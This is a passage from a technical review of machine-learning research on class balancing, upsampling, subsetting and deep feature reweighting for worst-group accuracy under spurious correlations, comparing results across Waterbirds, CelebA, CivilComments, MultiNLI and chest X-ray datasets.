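LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit to the minority group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA. If an epoch has as many draws as the training set has images, upsampling makes each blond photograph appear 3.35 times per epoch on average, and each non-blond one 0.59 times. Over 20 epochs, each blond man would appear 67 times and each non-blond person 12 times, compared with 20 times for everyone under ERM. In CivilComments, each toxic comment would appear 88 times over the same period and each non-toxic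 one 11 times. With upweighting, each example appears once per epoch, but the rare ones have a multiplied effect on the loss, which encourages overfitting in much the same way.

A photograph of a blond woman recurs as often as one of a blond man. But there are 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, and relying on gender helps the network classify the women correctly while making it more likely to misclassify the men. A network that relies on gender can still fit the men by memorising details of their individual photographs.

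Other work confirms that networks memorise such groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) locates the memorised minority examples in a small share of a network's neurons. Interfering with these neurons sharply lowered accuracy on the minority groups but hardly affected the majority. In *FairDropout* (2025), switching off the neurons most critical to a minority training example improved worst-group accuracy on test data in about 75% of cases. *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data* (2026) bears more directly on balancing. With class-balanced sampling, performance on rare classes levelled off early and then got worse, whereas a related method with ordinary sampling kept improving on both rare and common classes.

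Hill and colleagues found the same collapse when they balanced groups instead of classes. Both upsampling and upweighting collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, group upsampling would show each blond man about 29 times per epoch. Group upweighting also collapsed on MultiNLI, where the classes are equal in size. Heavy weight on a few examples therefore seems to be enough to cause the collapse, even without class imbalance.

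Repetition alone cannot explain the collapse, though. On Waterbirds, 100 epochs of class upsampling would show each waterbird about 215 times, far more often than any blond man appears in CelebA training, yet there was no collapse. One possible reason is that the Waterbirds run is shorter. At a batch size of 32, it has about 15,000 steps, while the CelebA run has about 102,000.

A second mechanism could bring accuracy back down to the level of ERM without any harm from repetition. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting examples affects a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades over later epochs if the network can separate the training classes. A short calculation shows why. Let $m$ be the margin of an example, meaning the log-odds that the classifier gives to the correct class. When $m$ is large, the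 usual loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by the class-imbalance ratio $\gamma$ gives

$$\gamma e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log\gamma)}.$$

Upweighting is therefore equivalent to subtracting a constant from the margin, which is 1.74 for CelebA. If the network can fit every example, the margins keep growing as training continues, and the constant matters less and less. In the simplest case, logistic regression without regularisation on separable data, the classifier ends up with the same boundary whatever the weights.

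In practice, training stops well before this limit. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA to a loss of about 0.001, and an example with that loss has a margin of 6.9, so a shift of 1.74 is still a quarter of the margin. The theory does explain why reweighting should work best with regularisation or early stopping, as *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports from earlier experiments, including some with group DRO. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when the weights still have an effect.

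The two mechanisms are compatible, and the experiments do not clearly distinguish between them. If the effect of the weights fades during training, accuracy should return to the level of ERM, as the poster reports. Overfitting could push it below that level.

### Subsetting on CelebA and Waterbirds

Subsetting repeats no class more than another, so it should avoid the collapse. LaBonte and colleagues found that it worked well on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Their explanation is that subsetting is harmful when the larger class contains a small group. The group counts show the difference, with expected values for the classes that lose examples:

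| Dataset | Group | Before | After class subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| | landbirds on water | 184 | 56 |
| | waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
| | waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| CelebA | non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 |
| | non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 |
| | blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| | blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |

In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so subsetting removes none of it. Their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Being male also becomes a weaker predictor of non-blond hair, because the share of men who are not blond falls from 98% to 89%.

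In Waterbirds, landbirds on water belong to the larger class, so taking a class-balanced subset removes more than two thirds of their images and reduces their share of the data from 3.8% to 2.5%. The background also becomes more misleading for them, because the proportion of birds on water that are waterbirds rises from 85% in the full training set to 95% in the subset.

Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest that class subsetting does damage by both changing the proportions and discarding images. The change in proportions cannot be the only cause, because class upsampling produces the same proportions on average and did not do the same damage. The loss of images cannot be the only cause either, because group subsetting also keeps just 56 landbirds on water, and Hill and colleagues found that it performs well on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 86.1%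 with class upsampling, which keeps all 184 landbirds on water but has the stronger correlation. Accuracy was 89.1% with group subsetting, which keeps 56 but removes the correlation, and 82.4% with class subsetting, which has both disadvantages.

Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsetting, suggesting that it can easily discard the few examples of the worst group. This explanation fits Waterbirds but not CivilComments, where they measured their lowest score, 51.2%. Subsetting keeps every toxic comment there, and even the smaller of the two non-toxic groups would still have about 11,600 examples, so the cause of the low score remains unclear.

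*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* offers a theoretical explanation for why discarding data can help. It shows that the tails of the data distribution, meaning its most extreme examples, are important to the worst-group accuracy of linear classifiers. A larger class tends to contain more extreme examples, which can push the decision boundary towards the smaller class.

### Mixture balancing

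LaBonte and colleagues combined subsetting and upsampling in a method they call mixture balancing:

1. Choose a class ratio between 1:1 and the original one, for example 3:1.
2. Before training, randomly discard examples of the larger class until the data have this ratio. The subset then stays fixed.
3. Train on the subset with class upsampling.

A ratio of 1:1 gives subsetting, and the original ratio gives upsampling. On CivilComments, a 3:1 mixture keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and 91,545 of the 238,523 non-toxic ones. Each toxic comment then recurs three times as often as each non-toxic one, compared with almost eight times as often under upsampling. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture keeps about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as subsetting does.

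Discarding data and upsampling are both necessary. LaBonte and colleagues also tried keeping the whole dataset and drawing the classes in an intermediate ratio, but this worked less well because the batches were still unbalanced.

They compared three validation scores for choosing between the methods and mixture ratios: worst-group accuracy, worst-class accuracy (the lowest accuracy over the classes), and a "bias-unsupervised" score from earlier work on selecting models without group labels. Only worst-group accuracy needs group labels. The table gives the methods selected by each score, with their worst-group accuracy on the test set. Worst-group and worst-class accuracy share a column because they led to the same choices.

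| Dataset | Chosen by worst-group or worst-class accuracy | Chosen by the bias-unsupervised score |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | mixture balancing at 2:1, 81.1% | upsampling, 79.9% |
| CelebA | subsetting, 74.1% | subsetting, 74.1% |
| CivilComments | mixture balancing at 3:1, 77.6% | mixture balancing at 3:1, 77.6% |

Mixture balancing was the best method on Waterbirds and CivilComments, though its lead over upsampling on Waterbirds was only 1.2 points, from three runs. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse considerably but did not beat subsetting. The results also depend on network size. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports that mixture balancing on Waterbirds reached 69.2% with the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 and 81.1% with the Base model.

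### Tuned models and finished training runs

Idrissi and colleagues recommend class upsampling over class subsetting, while LaBonte and colleagues warn that upsampling can end up no better than ERM and report that subsetting worked best on CelebA. Much of this disagreement comes from what they measured. Idrissi and colleagues report results for the best model found by a search that used group labels, whereas LaBonte and colleagues report results at the end of training with fixed settings.

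The two papers largely agree on what happens during training. Idrissi and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy peaking early and then declining on the real datasets with class upsampling, group upsampling and group DRO, although LaBonte and colleagues write that earlier work had seen this collapse only in an artificial example. LaBonte and colleagues accept that well-tuned early stopping appears to mitigate the collapse.

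The two setups differ in more than early stopping. On CelebA, the best class-upsampling model of Idrissi and colleagues came from about epoch 19 of 60, while LaBonte and colleagues trained for 20 epochs in total. Idrissi's tuned model also used 100 times the weight decay, a different network and a different training algorithm. These differences could matter as much as the stopping point, and neither paper isolates their effects.

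Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much their results depend on tuning. In one test, they selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. In another, they allowed only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, though they still used group labels to choose among them. Subtracting the drops they report from the original scores gives these averages over the four datasets, in per cent:

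| Method | Full tuning with group labels | Selected by average accuracy | Weak weight decay, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Class subsetting | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 |
| Group subsetting | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

Every method lost at least 10 points when selection ignored the groups, far more than the 2.7 points that separate class upsampling from ERM. The tuned scores are therefore too optimistic for someone without group labels. Worst-class accuracy may be a better guide than average accuracy, since it picked the same method as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets that LaBonte and colleagues tested. But they used it only to choose a balancing method, and it is still unknown whether it would also find good learning rates and stopping points.

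Even without early stopping, class upsampling stayed 5.6 points ahead of ERM on average (last column), a better result than the collapse would suggest. The collapse is a risk under some common settings, but long training does not always cancel the benefit of balancing.

### A whole-network score cannot locate the benefit

All these experiments balance the classes while training the features and the last layer together, and then score the complete network, so they cannot show which of the two improved. The derivation for long-tailed data showed that class balancing can change predictions by shifting only the last layer's intercept, which raises the smaller class's score for every input.

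The pattern of gains is consistent with that simpler explanation. Under ERM, the worst groups are blond men in CelebA and toxic comments that mention an identity in CivilComments. Both belong to the smaller class, so a higher intercept for that class would raise their accuracy even if the features stayed the same. Class upsampling brought its largest gains on these two datasets and almost none on MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced. However, better features could also have produced this pattern.

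The collapse is just as ambiguous, since overfitting could damage the features, the last layer or both. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer can restore accuracy after a collapse, which suggests that much of the damage is in the last layer.

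## Do balanced and unbalanced training learn different features?

The long-tailed experiments compared balanced and unbalanced features by freezing them and fitting a new last layer to each in the same way, but they measured accuracy per class. The standard tool for worst-group accuracy is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* as a way to repair a network after training.

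### Deep feature reweighting step by step

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full training set, without balancing classes or groups.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and compute the features of the held-out examples, usually the validation set. Rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Form a group-balanced subset by keeping every held-out example of the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each other group.
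4. Fit a logistic regression to this subset, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes labelled $y_i = \pm 1$, step 4 minimises

$$\sum_{i} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w^{\top}\phi(x_i) + b)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This $\ell_1$ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the new last layer ignores the corresponding features. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the constant $\lambda$ by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refitted on the whole set.

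The penalty matters because the subsets are small. On Waterbirds, a balanced subset has only 532 images for 2,048 features, and worst-group accuracy was 87.7% without the penalty and 92.9% with it. Averaging helps because each subset discards most of the larger groups. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85%, and an average of three fits reached 88.6%.

Kirichenko and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies, in per cent. Unlike DFR, group DRO needs group labels for the entire training set.

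| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| ERM, then DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR was within about 1.5 points of group DRO on three of the four datasets and three points below it on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the new last layer relies less on the background, which is usually a reliable clue.

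Retraining more of the network on the same held-out data did not help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, 83.0% when they also retrained the last block, and 77.8% when they retrained every layer from scratch.

### Core features with the wrong weights

To explain these results, Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that ERM learns the core features well even when its predictions depend heavily on the spurious ones, and that the problem is in the weights of the last layer. They tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the background matched the class, and measuring worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

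| Training images | Ordinary test images (%) | Birds on grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches class 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches class 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches class | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Networks trained with a stronger correlation did worse on misleading backgrounds, but their accuracy on birds without a background hardly changed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score a network gives an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A strong background score can therefore outweigh a correct bird score. A new last layer can reverse this by shrinking the background's contribution.

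In a harsher test, they removed all the small groups from the feature-learning data. On CelebA, the network saw no blond men while learning its features. Its original last layer had a worst-group accuracy of 21.7%, and refitting that layer on a group-balanced subset of the training set raised this to 89.0%. The same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments.

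On CelebA, these features outperformed features learned from the full training set, which reached 80.7% with the same kind of refit. The reason appears to be memorisation. Once a network has memorised particular photographs of blond men, its features for those photographs no longer resemble its features for new ones, so a last layer fitted to them generalises poorly. This is why DFR uses held-out data.

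Class balancing would make a network see blond men more often or give them more weight. If features learned without any blond men already support 89% accuracy, balancing has little room to improve those features. The hypothesis has exceptions, mainly when the spurious feature predicts the class perfectly and the core feature is much harder to learn.

### The same refit for balanced and unbalanced features

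In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) turned DFR into a measure of feature quality. They trained networks by ERM, class upsampling, group upsampling and group DRO, refitted every last layer with DFR, and compared the results. (Like Idrissi and colleagues, they use the name "reweighting" for upsampling.)

ERM and the two upsampling methods used the same settings on each dataset, and these were not tuned for worst-group accuracy. Training lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds, 20 on the other image datasets and 10 on the text datasets. Group DRO had an advantage because Izmailov and colleagues used group labels to tune its settings and choose when to stop training.

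They also added two datasets that look less like the photographs in ImageNet. One contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, grouped into five regions of the world. The other contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain, a tube that treats it, so a network can learn to look for the tube.

Each cell below gives the score before and after the refit. Scores are worst-group accuracies in per cent, except for the X-rays.

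| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Satellite images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 → 91.1 | 44.0 → 89.4 | 61.0 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 72.6 | 31.4 → 41.6 | 68.8 → 71.6 |
| Class upsampling | 65.4 → 90.4 | 46.1 → 88.3 | 63.4 → 78.5 | 68.0 → 72.2 | 30.5 → 40.9 | 71.3 → 72.5 |
| Group upsampling | 67.7 → 91.3 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 73.5 → 79.3 | 62.0 → 71.6 | 31.2 → 41.1 | – |
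| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7 → 89.9 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 80.4 → 77.3 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 33.1 → 42.5 | – |

Before the last layer was refit, group DRO led ERM by 21.8 points on Waterbirds and 46.6 on CelebA. Afterwards, it trailed by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and led by 1.7 on CelebA. Across all six datasets, no method beat ERM by more than two points after refitting. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO succeeds mainly by weighting the features better in the last layer.

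On five of the six datasets, class-upsampled features scored 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than ERM features. These differences are close to the variation between runs, which suggests that the two kinds of features are about equally good. The advantage of unbalanced features is much smaller than in the long-tailed experiments, as we would expect if the harm to balanced features comes from repeating rare examples.

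The strongest evidence comes from CelebA and CivilComments, where the classes are unequal and the features have to adapt to the task. Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning because a network pretrained on ImageNet reaches 88.2% after DFR without any training on Waterbirds. MultiNLI is also a poor test because its classes are already balanced. On the satellite images, some of the improvement after refitting comes from the new last layer adapting to change over time, since the validation and test images are more recent than the training images.

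### The chest X-rays

The chest X-rays are the only dataset on which class-balanced features did better than ERM features, by 0.9 points. Their classes are also severely imbalanced, with 95% of the training images showing patients without a collapsed lung. The 0.9-point difference is larger than the variation between the three runs of each method, but this test differs from the others in two ways.

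Izmailov and colleagues scored it by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. They calculated AUC separately for sick patients with and without a chest drain and kept the lower value. Before the refit, class upsampling raised this value by 2.5 points. The gain must come from better last-layer weights, better features, or both. A shift in the intercept, the simplest way for class balancing to help, adds the same constant to every score and leaves AUC unchanged. Refitting removed about two thirds of the gain, which suggests that the weights account for most of it.

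The refit was also unusual because it used no balancing. The dataset has no known images of healthy patients with a chest drain, so Izmailov and colleagues could not balance the groups in the usual way. They instead fitted the last layer to all 11,218 validation images, of which only 504 show sick patients. The remaining 0.9 points could mean that class balancing helps a network learn slightly better features when one class is very rare, or that class-balanced features suit an unbalanced refit better. Izmailov and colleagues used class reweighting on this dataset in their later experiments because of the heavy imbalance.

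### Features after a collapse

Izmailov and colleagues also saw worst-group accuracy collapse during long training with class upsampling. They refitted the last layer both at the end of training and at the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Comparing the two results shows whether the features had deteriorated as well.

| Class upsampling | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
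|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the best point | 74.5 → 89.1 | 76.8 → 89.6 | 78.9 → 76.9 |
| End of training | 65.4 → 90.4 | 46.1 → 88.3 | 63.4 → 78.5 |

On CelebA, stopping early raised worst-group accuracy by 30.7 points before the last layer was retrained, but by only 1.3 points afterwards. On the other two datasets, the features from the end of training scored slightly higher than the early ones. The core features were still present at the end of training, so the collapse in accuracy happened mostly in the last layer.

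Group upsampling on CelebA is a partial exception. After the refit, its features from the end of training scored 85.4%, four points below ERM features, while its early-stopped features scored 89.8%. Group upsampling repeats each blond man far more often than class upsampling does, so heavy repetition may damage features. But the drop appeared on only one dataset, and class upsampling showed no comparable loss.

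The length of ERM training had little effect on the features. On every dataset, five epochs or fewer were enough for near-optimal accuracy after DFR. Longer training did not reduce that accuracy, even where it lowered the accuracy of the original network. If class imbalance delays the learning of rare examples, the delay was too short to matter here.

A DFR score can underestimate what a network's features support. On CivilComments with early stopping, class upsampling scored 78.9% before the refit and 76.9% after it. The original last layer was also a linear classifier on those features, so the refit did not find the best one available. When each network is given the better of its two scores, group DRO's largest lead over ERM is still only 1.7 points, on CelebA.

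### What a group-balanced refit leaves open

Equal scores after DFR show that a linear classifier trained with group labels can predict the class about equally well from either set of features. Class-balanced last-layer retraining does not use group labels, and the spurious correlation remains in its data. Two sets of features could therefore score equally after DFR but differently after class-balanced retraining.

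Suppose two networks compute the same core feature $c$, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $+2$ for one class and $-2$ for the other. The background matches the class 95% of the time and is independent of $c$ within each class. Network A also computes the background exactly, as $a = \pm 1$, while network B does not compute it. On group-balanced data, the background is independent of the class, so the best weight for $a$ is zero and both networks classify 97.7% of every group correctly.

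On class-balanced data, the best log-odds for network A are

$$4c + a\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 4c + 2.94\,a.$$

In the two small groups, $a$ has the wrong sign and accuracy falls to 89.7%, while Network B's stays at 97.7%. The two sets of features would score the same under DFR, although their accuracy differs by eight points without group labels.

This could matter in practice because training changes how well a network represents the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender became harder to recover from the features of many networks as they trained on CelebA. If class balancing strengthened or weakened a spurious feature like gender, DFR results might not show the effects.

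Group labels can help a great deal at the second stage. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, with and without labels for the spurious feature. Without these labels, its version of DFR balances the held-out data across classes instead of groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Labels for spurious feature | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
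|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| ERM | yes | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 |
| DFR | no | 89.0 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 63.8 |
| DFR | yes | 91.0 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 68.5 |

The labels also affected model selection. Yang and colleagues picked the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set when they used the labels, and the one with the best worst-class accuracy on validation data when they didn't. ERM does not use the labels in training, so its five-point gain on CelebA comes from selection alone. DFR gained 16.7 points there, too much for selection to explain easily. On Waterbirds, DFR gained only two points, as expected, because the background is already unrelated to the class in the validation set.

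Kirichenko and colleagues report an even larger gap, but much of it has other causes. They compared DFR with several ways of retraining the last layer, including the classifier retraining that Kang and colleagues used on long-tailed data.

| Balancing in the refit | Data for the refit | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class upsampling | training set | 74.5 | 52.9 |
| Group upsampling | training set | 76.5 | 56.1 |
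| Group upsampling | validation set | 89.2 | 67.7 |
| Group subsetting | training set | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| Group subsetting (DFR) | validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 |

On CelebA, the top and bottom rows differ by 35.4 points, but replacing class labels with group labels accounts for only 3.2 of them. Held-out data and subsetting made much larger differences, although the subsetting rows also include the $\ell_1$ penalty and averaging. The comparison omits class balancing on held-out data, so it does not measure how well that method works.

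In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues made the most direct check, comparing balanced and unbalanced features after a class-balanced refit. They report nearly the same worst-group accuracy for both, so the problem in the constructed example does not seem to have been large on their datasets.

### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues also tested feature learning and classifier learning separately on a wider range of problems, including medical ones. They describe an image or text $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, such as the background, and split the probability of a class into three factors:

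$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The denominators cancel when we compare two classes, so class balancing changes only $P(y)$. This change is the intercept correction from the long-tailed experiments. The middle factor still contains the spurious correlation.

The factors lead to four ways training data can differ from test data. In a spurious correlation, the attribute predicts the class in training but not in testing. In attribute imbalance, some attribute values are rare in training, and in class imbalance, some classes are rare. Attribute generalisation is the hardest case because some attribute values never occur in training. Many datasets combine several of these types, so Yang and colleagues sorted each dataset by its dominant one.

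They then trained features in three ways (ordinary sampling, balanced sampling and reweighting) and combined each with the same three ways of training the classifier. By default, their experiments assume no attribute labels are available, so they balance classes. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets of each type.

| Dominant type | Balancing while learning features | Balancing while learning the classifier |
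|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, the whole benefit came from the classifier, which agrees with Izmailov and colleagues. The next table shows how large this benefit can be for individual methods. Its last row uses ERM features and retrains only the last layer, with class upsampling. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, with about nine times as many in one class as in the other, and its groups combine the class with the patient's race and gender.

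| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| Class upsampling throughout | 70.0 | 74.1 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| Class upsampling for the last layer only | 76.3 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 74.6 | 66.1 |

On CheXpert, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 32.9 points, and balancing the classes throughout training did no better. The main exception is CelebA, where upsampling throughout scored 4.5 points higher than retraining the last layer. These scores are for complete networks, so that lead could come from better features, a better last layer, or both.

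Yang and colleagues avoided the collapse on CelebA without group labels by selecting models on worst-class accuracy. Over all 12 datasets, stopping where worst-class accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 2.4 points below that of the best possible stopping point. The gap was 10.2 points when stopping where average accuracy was highest.

Attribute imbalance is the only type of shift for which balancing during feature learning helped and balancing the classifier did not. Yang and colleagues infer that ERM features are good enough only for certain kinds of shift. This is plausible, since a network may learn too little about a rare kind of example, but a gain of 1.1 points is weak support. On MultiNLI, which has attribute imbalance, class upsampling and class reweighting are both nearly the same as ERM, yet their scores differed by 2.6 points (66.8% and 64.2%), which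 must be almost entirely noise.

The result for attribute generalisation is even weaker evidence about class balancing. Two of the datasets that require it, ImageNetBG and Living17, have perfectly balanced classes, so balancing had nothing to correct in either stage, and class reweighting gave exactly the same scores as ERM on both. No reweighting of the training data could have supplied the missing backgrounds or subtypes.

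## The two-by-two test of class balancing at each stage

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues tested whether unbalanced features are good enough for someone who has only class labels, a question that equal scores after DFR don't settle. They measured worst-group accuracy with and without class balancing during feature learning and last-layer retraining, covering all four combinations.

### Set-up and results

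In the first stage, they fine-tuned the usual pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT. Training lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds, 20 on CelebA and 10 on each text dataset. They took the learning rate and other settings from earlier work without tuning them, and they did not stop early.

For the second stage, they trained a new last layer on half of the validation set (9,934 images for CelebA and 22,590 comments for CivilComments). They kept the first-stage settings, except that they trained the new layer for 100 epochs on CelebA. This is simpler than the original DFR procedure because it uses one run of ordinary minibatch training with a fixed penalty on the weights.

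They used upsampling whenever they balanced the classes, at either stage. They ran every combination with three random seeds. The table gives the mean worst-group accuracy on the test sets, in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Feature learning (ERM) | Last-layer retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Unbalanced | 87.5 ± 0.7 | 45.4 ± 2.3 | 54.7 ± 5.8 | 64.5 ± 0.8 |
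| Balanced | Unbalanced | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 41.9 ± 1.4 | 57.6 ± 4.2 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Unbalanced | Balanced | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 71.1 ± 2.4 | 78.4 ± 2.5 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of balancing one stage while the other stays the same, in percentage points:

| Stage balanced | Other stage | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
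|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Features unbalanced | +4.8 | +25.7 | +23.7 | +0.2 |
| Last layer | Features balanced | +4.6 | +31.8 | +22.8 | +0.1 |
| Feature learning | Last layer unbalanced | +0.5 | −3.5 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Feature learning | Last layer balanced | +0.3 | +2.6 | +2.0 | 0.0 |

On CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets with the most unequal classes, balancing the classes when retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 23 to 32 points. Balancing them during feature learning changed it by less than four points in either direction. The 25.7-point gain on CelebA is about 13 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

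Class-balanced retraining of the last layer lowered average accuracy on these two datasets. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 92.0% with ERM to 87.1%, and on CelebA it fell from 94.4% to 93.6%.

### Balanced features with an unbalanced last layer

The second row of the results, in which a balanced first stage precedes an unbalanced second one, has little practical use, but it helps locate the benefit of balancing. LaBonte and colleagues also measured the networks before any retraining:

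| Complete network after ERM | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 72.4 ± 1.0 | 44.1 ± 0.9 | 63.8 ± 6.2 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |
| Balanced | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |

On CelebA, class balancing during the main training run raised the complete network's worst-group accuracy from 44.1% to 66.3%. But when LaBonte and colleagues kept that network's features and retrained its last layer without balancing, accuracy fell to 41.9%, slightly below the 45.4% of a network trained without balancing at either stage. Retraining left the features unchanged, so most of the gain must have been in the discarded last layer.

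The retraining also switched from training images to held-out ones, which could itself have lowered accuracy. But the unbalanced network went through the same switch, and its accuracy hardly changed (44.1% before, 45.4% after).

A more serious objection is that balanced training might have produced better features that an unbalanced last layer could not use. The balanced last layer tests this by giving both sets of features the same chance to do well on the smaller class. With that layer, the features from balanced training led by only 2.6 points, compared with 22.2 originally. We would expect this if class balancing acts mainly through the intercept, which any new last layer learns from scratch.

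CivilComments led to the same result, although balancing did not improve the complete network there (60.2% against 63.8%, with a standard error of about four points on the difference). Retraining only its last layer, again with class balancing, raised worst-group accuracy to 80.4%. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues attributed the complete network's low score to the collapse that class upsampling causes over long training. Retraining recovered about 20 points without changing the features, so they had survived the collapse.

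The new last layer needs data that the network has not trained on. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layers of balanced networks on the training set, again with class balancing, accuracy was 66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments, at most two points higher than before retraining. With held-out data, accuracy was 73.7% and 80.4%.

### Balancing only one of the two stages

A team that can balance at only one stage would want to compare the cheap stage directly with the expensive one. For a fair comparison, the balanced network should also have the held-out data. LaBonte and colleagues trained such networks, adding half of the validation set to the training set:

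| Balancing | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout ERM, no retraining | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
| Only when the last layer is retrained | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 71.1 ± 2.4 | 78.4 ± 2.5 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |

Balancing only the last layer did better on the three datasets with unequal classes, although the lead on CelebA is within the noise. On MultiNLI, retraining lost 4.5 points for reasons unrelated to class balance. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the network needed more data in the first stage of training on MultiNLI.

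Hill and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later argued that the retrained networks look so strong on CelebA and CivilComments largely because upsampling had degraded the balanced networks used for comparison. Better-tuned balanced training would have been a stronger baseline. On CelebA, for example, Izmailov and colleagues reached 76.8% with class upsampling and early stopping, without retraining the last layer, though they needed group labels to decide when to stop.

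This criticism applies to the comparison between retraining and balanced ERM. It applies less to the comparison between balanced and unbalanced features, since both sets of features received the same new last layer.

### Is balancing during ERM "optional"?

LaBonte and colleagues conclude that class balancing in the ERM stage is "optional", and contrast this with the results of Idrissi and colleagues. In a figure caption, they call it "unnecessary", provided that the last layer is retrained with balancing. Both findings can hold, because Idrissi and colleagues scored complete networks and never retrained the last layer.

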